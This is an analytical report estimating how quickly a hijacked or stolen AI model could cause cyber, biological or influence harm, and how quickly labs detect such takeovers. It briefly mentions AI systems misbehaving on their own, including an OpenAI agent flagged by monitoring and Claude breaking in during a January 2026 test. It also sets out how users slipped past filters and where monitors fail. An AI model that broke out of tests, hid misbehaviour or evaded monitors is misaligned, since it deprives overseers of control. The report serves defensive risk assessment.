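The ranges below combine the measured cases with the adjustments for pauses, faster work and missing stages. High confidence means several independent cases agree, and low confidence means the range depends on one or two cases or on reasoning alone.

| Harm | What the intruder has at the start | Time to harm | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a company's database | A working password or key | 2 minutes to 6 hours | High |
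| Copying a database after breaking in | A target with an exposed flaw | 20 minutes to 10 hours | Medium |
| Encrypting or deleting a company's data | A leaked key or an exposed flaw | 10 minutes to 10 hours | Medium for the upper end, low for the lower |
| Stealing from dozens of companies | Access to a supplier they share | Hours to 2 days | Low |
| Finding a serious new flaw | A capable model and the skill to direct it | 2 days to a month | Low |
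| Stealing from a particular well-defended company | No access | Half a day to several months | Medium |
| Disrupting physical infrastructure | Access to the operator's office network | Days to months | Low |

The lower ends of these ranges are more likely to fall than to rise. Most of the attackers used older or weaker models than a thief could get access to today, and some lost time to pauses or human approval that a better-organized intruder could avoid. The upper ends depend more on the victims. A company that fixes known flaws, limits what each key can do and protects its most important systems separately can make an attack take days instead of minutes.

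## Biological harm: short access, long laboratory work

In most of the cyberattacks above, the harm came within hours of the intruder's first command. Biological harm would come much later, because someone with good advice from an AI model still has to get materials, work in a laboratory and repeat failed experiments. This delay doesn't give the AI developer more time to respond, because the intruder can save the model's answers and use them after losing access.

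### When access ends and when the danger ends

For the developer, the point of no return comes when the intruder has saved the last answer they need and can't get elsewhere. Suppose an intruder with a stolen key asks a model 30 questions between 2 and 3 p.m. on a Monday and then spends six months in a laboratory. The developer's point of no return is 3 p.m. on Monday. If cutting off access takes 30 minutes, an alert at 2:15 would keep the last 15 minutes of answers from the intruder. An alert on Tuesday wouldn't keep any answers from them, even though the laboratory work hasn't started.

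Other people still have most of the six months to stop the work. A supplier can refuse an order, an employer can stop a project and the police can investigate, but they are unlikely to do any of this without a warning. The developer may be the only organization able to see what the intruder asked, so if it discovers the intrusion on Tuesday, it should read the questions before closing the case. It can do that only if it has kept them, and it doesn't keep them for customers with zero data retention.

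### Five cases at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons as well as medicines. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence about its own platform before. The researchers had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, so their access was unauthorized. But they were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The cases are evidence of how quickly someone can get help from a model and how well filters limit that help, but not of how long an attack would take.

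| What the users worked on | Length of access | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox | About an hour | A complete draft, from Opus 5 |
| Plans for experiments on bird flu | Several weeks | Mostly clerical help, from two of the weakest models |
| A grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | None for the blocked requests | Nothing at first, then editing help with later documents |
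| Toxins, in two separate cases | Not stated | Research help, which the filters mostly allowed |

The first case matters most for timing. A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Opus 5 to draft a whole application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and plans for what to do if the experiments failed. The filters allowed it because the research focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Even if Anthropic had closed the account within a day, the customer would probably already have saved the draft.

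Producing a dangerous pathogen takes much more work than writing a grant application. The applicants described having a high-containment laboratory, which few intruders would have. The case suggests that an hour is long enough for someone with such a laboratory to get a research plan.

The bird flu researcher had far more time but got weaker help. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies and interpreting data. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of research, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. Length of access alone is therefore a poor measure of biological risk. A developer also has to know which model was used and what its filters allowed.

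In the third case, in May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developers had also set it up to use other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

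Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, which now emphasized that the changes made the virus lose abilities. A filter that blocks a request before the model answers has no detection latency, but it works only on requests it recognizes and only on one company's models.

Harmful requests can be very hard to recognize. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In a separate article about its biology filters, Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like normal research. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague.

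### Trials with novices

Tests of the models alone suggest that they could help a great deal. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026). Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. These tests don't show whether a novice can turn a model's answers into working experiments, which the nonprofit Active Site tested in a real laboratory.

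*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

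Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on parts of the work. In one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

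So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the results from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish, much higher than the actual rates. They overestimated both how much AI would help and how well novices would do without it.

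Novices gain much more from AI when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They worked on ten tasks, such as troubleshooting virology problems. The longest took up to 13 hours, according to Scale AI, which ran the study with the nonprofit SecureBio. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. The models often did better still without the novices, so a person who doesn't know biology can make a model's answers worse.

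The two studies' results are compatible if a model can supply much of the knowledge that a novice lacks but little of the manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can demonstrate manual techniques. Neither study provides much evidence about trained biologists. No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps them in a laboratory, although they could do the most with a short period of access.

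### What current system cards conclude

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

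Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats the model as past the first threshold, as a precaution, but not the second. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same conclusion, as does the November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

These conclusions depend partly on exercises that tested how much planning a short period of access can replace. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the general biologists' plans from those of the plant disease specialists. In the Mythos 5.2 exercises, teams again had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. For Opus 5.5, the estimate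 was 8.4 days.

An intruder with two working days of access to Mythos 5.2 might therefore get three weeks' worth of planning. The plan would still need a lot of work, because no team's report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's testers found Mythos 5.1 getting quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and presenting guesses as doses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A novice might discover a mistake only when an experiment fails weeks later, and would then need the model again.

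Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the second threshold but isn't convinced that these tests would reveal in advance when a model crosses it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, wants larger exercises with human participants and independent risk assessments.

### Is hands-on skill still the main barrier?

People who think skill and materials matter most can point to the laboratory trial. At the top of its estimated range, AI would make a novice 2.35 times as likely to finish the core tasks, so about 15% would finish instead of 7%. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, where they didn't have to buy materials or set up equipment, and they did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A real attacker would also have to avoid attention. Saving 13 working days of planning would make little difference to a project that needs six months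 of laboratory work.

Others argue that the trial is out of date. Its participants mostly used models from mid-2025, after only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as a worst case. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also argues that AI agents can increasingly carry out some of the design work instead of only explaining it. An expert can use them to test far more designs than before. Automated laboratories may eventually take over some of the manual work too.

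The two sides are partly talking about different people. The evidence that a lack of hands-on skill holds people back comes from novices, while the argument about agents is strongest for experts who already have the skill and a laboratory. A trial with 2026 models and trained biologists would do the most to settle the disagreement. Until then, a developer has good reason to worry more about a skilled intruder with a few hours of access than about a beginner with the same access.

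### A novice and an expert with the same stolen key

A novice can't get all the help they need in one session, because nobody can predict which experiments will fail or why. Participants in the laboratory trial sent a model an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 850 over the eight weeks. An expert already knows how to do most of the work, can spot a bad answer, and may need help with only one difficult step.

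The table applies the first section's formula, with a 30-minute cutoff, to both of them and to a skilled team that wants a full research plan.

| Intruder | Access needed | Chance of prevention if detection takes an hour on average | If it takes a day | If it takes ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a few questions | 1 hour | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Skilled team that wants a research plan | 16 hours | Nearly 100% | 48% | 6% |
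| Novice who needs help throughout | 8 weeks | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.6% |

All three access times are rough. The hour is an assumption based on the grant application, and a single good answer could take minutes. The 16 hours is the time limit Anthropic set for its exercises, so a team might need more or less. Eight weeks is near the low end for a novice, since about 94% of the participants hadn't finished the core tasks by then.

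The novice's row also overstates what a cutoff achieves. It holds only if the novice can't get another key, but a reseller's subscriber may be back online the same day. A novice could also switch to an open model, the best of which are probably better by now than the models in the 2025 trial. A cutoff therefore removes only the extra help that a frontier model gives over an open one. Volume alarms may not catch the novice either, because 23 prompts a day is no more than a thief may send while quietly testing a stolen key.

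No realistic cutoff is fast enough to stop the expert, so filters that block the answer matter more than the speed of revocation. But some customers have permission to bypass those filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong biology safeguards. Biomedical research organizations can apply to use Mythos instead. An expert who hijacked one of their accounts would face much weaker filters from the first prompt, so a developer should watch these accounts more closely than any others.

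### What stolen weights change

Stealing the weights bypasses the filters entirely. In an earlier system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also said that the decision to keep the model below the second threshold was much less clear than for earlier models.

The expert can get answers that a filter would have blocked, and the novice can return to the model after every failed experiment for a year. The developer has to stop the copying before it finishes, which may be months before either of them asks the model about biology.

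Stealing the weights also makes it harder for others to intervene during the laboratory work. The developer may be able to tell the authorities what an intruder asked a hijacked model, but after a theft of weights it has no record of the questions and can warn only that the model was stolen. The thief still needs materials, equipment and skill, and some suppliers check orders for dangerous genetic sequences. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design around such checks, the model met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that this test reliably predicts whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

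## Influence: building an audience or taking over one that exists

An influence operation tries to sway opinion or behavior while hiding who is behind it. A stolen key lets an intruder generate material quickly, but the slow part is usually getting real people to see it. Building an audience from nothing takes weeks or months and often fails, while an intruder who takes over a channel that people already follow may need only minutes to reach them.

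### Why writing is quick and reaching people is slow

If a model takes 30 seconds to write a news article, one session could write 9,000 articles in about three days, and 100 parallel sessions could write them in 45 minutes.

Those articles have almost no readers on the day they appear. A new website ranks low in search results, a new social media account has no followers, and platforms look for batches of new accounts that behave alike. Operators therefore often wait before using an account. Anthropic describes an Istanbul company that sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Its software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before the operation began. Customers could choose how many artificial views to give a politician's posts, and one request was for a million. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation reached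 real communities.

Cutting off access to the model does less to stop an influence operation than to stop a cyberattack. Published articles stay online, and the operator can produce new ones with an open model that writes well enough.

### How researchers grade reach

Researchers often grade an influence operation on a six-category scale that Nimmo (2020) proposed in *The Breakout Scale*. "Breakout" here means spreading beyond the community where the operators first planted their material, and is unrelated to breakout time inside a computer network.

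| Category | How far the material spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish network that posted 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and went silent within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
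| Four | Mainstream media | A false World Cup story from an Iranian operation, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent figures | WikiLeaks' offer to publish emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the US Democratic Party |
| Six | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | The resignation of the party's chair after the leak |

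An operation can move up and down the scale. In September 2014, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid staff to run fake American accounts, had spread little beyond those accounts. It took about two years to reach Category Six, by late 2016. By October 2019 it was back to a single platform with limited spread.

Category Four roughly marks the point at which closing the operator's accounts will no longer stop a story, because newspapers and broadcasters are repeating it. A correction might still stop it.

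The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but is less suited to others. A hijacked chatbot that argued privately with a million users would rank no higher than Category Two if nobody repeated its claims elsewhere.

### Seventy news sites and one radio station

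Two operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how much an existing audience matters. LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, ran the larger one, GTG-54002. The agency registered domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025, gave each site a matching X account, and added more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles.

The agency used Claude to write articles and slant real ones, sometimes rewriting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 127 per site. On September 11, 2025, its sites posted nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

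Anthropic rated the network Category Two, and most of the articles it identified drew little response from real people. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. But the report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the network had at least 11 weeks after that September day. A longer run might have brought in readers, but thousands of articles had not done so by the time Anthropic stopped the operation.

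In the other operation, GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, Central African Republic, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for the local station Radio Lengo Songo. The operator told the model to remove anything that made the text look machine-written. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets also carried it. Anthropic learned of the operation from an outside group and rated it Category Four.

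This operator already had listeners. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded the station in 2017, so it had been on the air for about eight years. A script could reach an audience the day it was written. When Anthropic removed the account, the operator lost access to the model it used to write scripts but kept the station.

Anthropic reported on nine influence operations and found the widest real reach where state media distributed the material. Even with that distribution, one post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views on a Telegram channel linked to Russia's Sputnik news agency.

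Operators can also reach an outlet's existing audience by tricking its editors into publishing fabricated stories. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian effort that OpenAI stopped. The operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some outlets published them.

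### A chatbot with altered instructions

Millions of people already ask chatbots for facts and advice, so someone who controls a popular chatbot's standing instructions immediately has an audience. Getting that control requires working at the company that runs the chatbot or having access to its systems, so a customer's stolen API key isn't enough.

This happened to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone got around its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary.

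xAI's statement gives no time for the discovery or the repair, but press reports narrow them down. Users noticed the strange answers on Wednesday afternoon, and by Thursday morning the answers had changed, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). The Daily Beast reports that most of the posts had disappeared by Wednesday afternoon. Depending on which account is right, the change lasted between about six hours and a little over a day.

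The Daily Beast cites a count of more than 20 off-topic posts, and nobody has shown that they changed anyone's opinion. The change was also very easy to notice. In *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Platformer attributes this to the irrelevance of the answers and expects later attempts to be subtler.

After the incident, xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two months later, a faulty update by xAI itself made Grok post antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) includes the timeline that xAI published this time. The update went live at about 11 p.m. on July 7. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update. Even if xAI noticed only at noon, it took about three more hours to disable Grok.

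### Three minutes in April 2013

The fastest case with well-documented timing predates today's chatbots. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency, which had nearly 2 million followers. At 1:07 p.m. New York time, they posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama.

*Syrian hackers claim AP hack that tipped stock market by $136 billion* reports that the Dow Jones index of US shares began to fall at 1:08 and lost about 150 points, or 1%, before steadying at 1:10, when word spread that the hackers' message was false. By 1:13 it had regained almost all of the loss. At the low point, the companies in the broader S&P 500 index were worth $136.5 billion less, according to a Reuters estimate that KQED cites.

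ABC News reported in *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) that the AP disclosed the hack within ten minutes and that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. That response was fast compared with any case in the earlier sections, but the market had recovered nine minutes before the suspension, so the denial limited the damage and the suspension came too late to help.

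Most of the $136.5 billion was a paper loss that lasted a few minutes, but anyone who sold at 1:10 took a loss that the recovery didn't reverse. The market recovered quickly because the White House could easily show that the president was unhurt. A rumor that a large bank had run out of money would be harder to disprove, and frightened customers could withdraw their savings in the meantime.

The hackers needed to write only one sentence, so a frontier model would have added little to the attack. A model could now generate fake photographs and supporting posts, which might delay the correction. An intruder could also post from a trusted account by hijacking an agent that has permission to do so.

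### The last days before a vote

An election sets a deadline for correcting false stories. A candidate can answer a story that appears a month before the vote, and reporters can investigate it, but many people will vote without hearing the answer if the story appears the night before.

For weeks before the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, fake videos showed celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. US intelligence blames Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Six days before the vote, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described videos that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates.

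The deadline also differs from voter to voter. Early voting in Ohio was under way by October 9, so some people voted almost four weeks before election day, and a correction on November 2 could not change their votes.

Acting the evening before an election leaves less time for a correction, but it doesn't help an operator find an audience. Opening 70 new websites that late will probably reach almost nobody, whereas taking over a broadcaster's account could reach a large share of its followers before anyone can respond.

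### What persuasion experiments measured

Reaching people matters only if the message changes what they think or do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes.

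AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to the length and speed of human replies, AI did no better than coached debaters.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among 2,782 people surveyed again. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that a conversation a week before a vote matters far more than one several months earlier.

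Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to a hijacked assistant. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

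| Kind of persuasion | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

(A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's views vary.) The shift of one percentage point is small enough to be chance.

After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more openings, but by the end it still hadn't come up with 40% of them. People who did get the message changed their views little, and those whose conversations offered more openings changed no more than the rest. A hidden campaign that lasted only a few days would probably have reached far fewer people.

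Users were also more likely to call the altered chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as before. Velez and colleagues conclude that changing a chatbot's instructions may not be enough to persuade people both effectively and secretly. The Grok case fits this conclusion, since the change pushed its message into every subject and people noticed within a day or so.

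A more determined intruder might have more influence, because the researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild and didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive. But they also chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to keep using the chatbot, so the same method might have even less effect in a real election.

### Why a study's effect doesn't give the time to change an election

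Multiplying the 21-point shift by a chatbot's number of users would overstate how much an intruder could sway an election in an afternoon, because users have to bring up the subject first. In the last week of September 2026, just before the midterms, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections roughly every 20 weeks.

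Suppose a million people vote in a state and one candidate leads by 10,000 votes. The intruder has to switch just over 5,000 votes, because each switch narrows the lead by two. If 100,000 of the voters use the hijacked chatbot ten times a week, they have about 5,100 conversations about elections each week. If each conversation is with a different person and is as persuasive as the open conversation in the experiment, the intruder switches about 1,070 votes a week and needs almost five weeks.

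The real time would probably be longer. Views of well-known candidates are harder to change than views of basic income, people who change their survey answers may not change their votes, and much of the effect from the first week would have faded by the fifth week. Rival campaigns would also be persuading people, and somebody would probably notice a chatbot that openly argued for one candidate. In a race decided by 500 votes, the same calculation gives less than two days, but an intruder can't know in advance which race will be that close.

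### How long each approach takes

Influence can take different amounts of time to cause serious harm, so this section gives separate ranges for building an audience and for taking over an existing one. The ranges apply to an intruder who already controls the account or chatbot in question.

| What the intruder does | Time to harm | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a network of fake sites and accounts | Two months to two years, and often never | Medium that it takes months, low for the exact figures |
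| Posts a false alert from a trusted account while markets are open | 1 to 3 minutes | Medium, because the one case has precise times |
| Spreads a false claim through a popular chatbot | Hours to a day | Low |
| Changes an election result through a popular chatbot | Weeks, or days in a very close race | Low |

The time range for building a network is based on a few operations that investigators exposed, so it may leave out successful ones that stayed hidden. Researchers also have no agreed way to tell when such a network has caused serious harm, since even a Category Six operation can lead to only a small protest. In 2016, for example, the Internet Research Agency secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston, which drew fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters.

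The main uncertainty in a takeover is how people will react. The 2013 message moved the market within a minute, while hours of Grok's answers had no measured effect. If people react as quickly as they did in 2013, the formula from the first section gives no chance of preventing harm with a 30-minute cutoff, however quickly the alert comes. The owner of a trusted account can gain time by requiring a second person to approve urgent posts, and can prepare a separate way to publish a denial if the account is hijacked.

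## Detecting a takeover: current delays and what limits them

Some of the attacks in the previous sections took minutes or hours, but most known takeovers have gone unnoticed for days or weeks. In many cases, the lab hasn't published how long it took to notice.

### How known cases came to light

The table lists cases by detection delay. Two of them, the OpenAI agent and the January test, involved models that misbehaved without an intruder, but they show how fast or slow a lab's monitoring can be.

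| Case | What brought it to light | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make a virus more dangerous | A safety filter | None for the blocked request |
| OpenAI agent that misbehaved | OpenAI's automated monitoring | Under 15 minutes |
| Stolen key of three developers in Mexico | The bill | About two days of heavy use |
| Discord group with access to Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's reporting | About two weeks |
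| Stolen key used by ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic's investigators | About three weeks of use |
| About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic's investigators | At least 11 weeks |
| Claude's break-in during a test in January 2026 | Anthropic's search of old transcripts | About seven months |
| Scripts for Radio Lengo Songo | A tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Not published |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Anthropic's internal detections | Not published |
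| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic's investigators | Not published |

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of the 15-minute case. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, so detection took at most 18 minutes. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

The seven-month delay happened partly because Anthropic's initial search didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in July and found three break-ins. The search left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found the fourth break-in there.

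Anthropic should be able to work out most of the unpublished delays, because it can see when an account sent its first suspicious prompt. If it published that date and the date of the ban, outsiders would learn more about its detection speed than they would from the number of accounts it banned.

Outsiders will probably keep finding some cases first. Anthropic can often see an influence operation while the operators are still building it, before a social media company could, but it can't follow the material once it leaves Claude. The radio scripts looked like a local journalist's work, but All Eyes on Wagner already knew who had funded the station.

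### Dwell times at other companies

There is far more data on break-ins at companies in general. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers attacks the firm investigated in 2025 across more than 16 industries.

| Intrusions | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | Median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 |
| Espionage | Median of 122 days |
| North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities | Median of 122 days |
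| Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor | Average of 393 days |

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told 44% of victims, many of whom must have learned of the intrusion only after the damage was done.

If the median time to detect stolen AI keys were also 14 days, and detection were equally likely in every hour, a lab that needs 30 minutes to cut off access after detection would have about a 0.5% chance of stopping a three-hour attack before it finished.

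But these figures are a poor guide to how fast an AI lab detects a hijacked model. Mandiant's intruders hide inside company networks, often on equipment that keeps few records. A hijacker's prompts all pass through servers run by the lab or its cloud partner, so a lab ought to detect the intrusion faster. The sample also leaves out companies that dealt with a break-in without Mandiant's help, and most of the attacks were of a familiar kind. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

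The espionage figure is more relevant to the theft of weights, because that thief has to hide in the lab's network. The median time to discovery is 122 days, so more than half of such intruders would still be undiscovered after the 100 days that a strict outbound limit adds to the theft. A lab that relies on such a limit therefore has to find spies faster than the typical company in Mandiant's sample.

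Intrusions can also go undetected for longer than a company keeps its logs. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a company that discovers a BRICKSTORM intrusion after 393 days may never learn how or when the intruder got in. A lab in that position wouldn't know how long it had taken to detect the intrusion.

### Signals from each route

A takeover can produce several kinds of signal, and the company that sees one first may not be the company that can interpret it.

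| Signal | How soon it can appear | Who can see it first |
|---|---|---|
| A key used from a new place or in a new way | With the first request | The lab or cloud provider that runs the servers |
| A jump in spending | Minutes after heavy use starts, which may be days after the theft | The lab or cloud provider, then the customer |
| Dangerous content | Before the model finishes its answer | Whoever runs the safety filter, usually the lab |
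| Unusual tool calls by an agent | With the first odd call | The agent's owner, and the lab if it monitors tool requests |
| A large transfer of weights | Seconds after copying starts | The lab, or the cloud provider that hosts the weights |

These are the earliest possible times. Someone still has to be watching, and the intruder has to do something unusual.

An intruder's traffic is easiest to notice on a small account. An intruder who sends 100 requests a day triples the traffic of a customer who normally sends 50, but adds only 1% to the traffic of a customer who sends 10,000. The larger customer's own traffic probably varies by more than that from day to day. A better signal on a large account is a request that the owner never makes, such as a call to a model the owner doesn't use or a check of the account's spending limit.

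Users can easily fake their location. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian state-aligned operations used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is. But they revealed their locations, employers and roles in their conversations with Claude, a mistake that a more careful operator wouldn't have made.

Safety classifiers check prompts and answers for dangerous material, but they don't check who is sending the prompts, so a thief who uses a stolen key for ordinary programming won't set one off. A classifier may flag a hijacked session, but it also flags legitimate researchers for the same reason, so the lab then has to find out whether the user is an intruder.

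Some harmful work becomes recognizable only when it repeats. The operator in Bangladesh used a program to request batches from Claude, each with exactly 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts. One batch might pass for a writing exercise, but 20 identical requests would be hard to explain. Anthropic has since built detectors for such patterns, but these detectors need hours or days of traffic instead of one message.

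An agent's owner usually knows best which tool calls are unusual. If an agent that has read invoices for six months suddenly requests every stored password, the owner should be suspicious at once. But the lab may see the same request from thousands of agents doing legitimate security work. The owner can also set a rule in advance, such as never allowing the invoice agent to open the password store, and have any attempt trigger an alert.

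These alerts depend on accurate, complete records. Rein says current models still seem bad at hiding their misbehavior and leave a lot of evidence in logs. He still recommends protecting the systems that record and display an agent's actions as security-critical infrastructure. If an agent has access to its own logs, a person who hijacks it could tell it to delete them.

A lab can raise an alarm before any weights leave its systems if someone reads the weight files in an unusual way. Slow leaks hidden in the model's normal answers are much harder to detect, as the tests in the section on stolen weights showed.

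### The false-alarm problem

Hijacked sessions are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a lab has 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are hijacked. Its detector catches 90% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Every day the lab gets 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 112 is real.

If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or a full working day for 105 people. A team of 20 can check only 19% of them in a day and will find about 17 of the hijacked sessions. The detector may have flagged the other hijacked sessions within seconds, but nobody acts on those alerts that day.

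A lab can therefore catch more intruders with a less sensitive detector if it raises fewer false alerts. If the lab adjusts its detector to catch only half of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flag only one legitimate session in 100,000, it gets 50 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Two people can check all of them in a day and find 50 hijacked sessions instead of 17.

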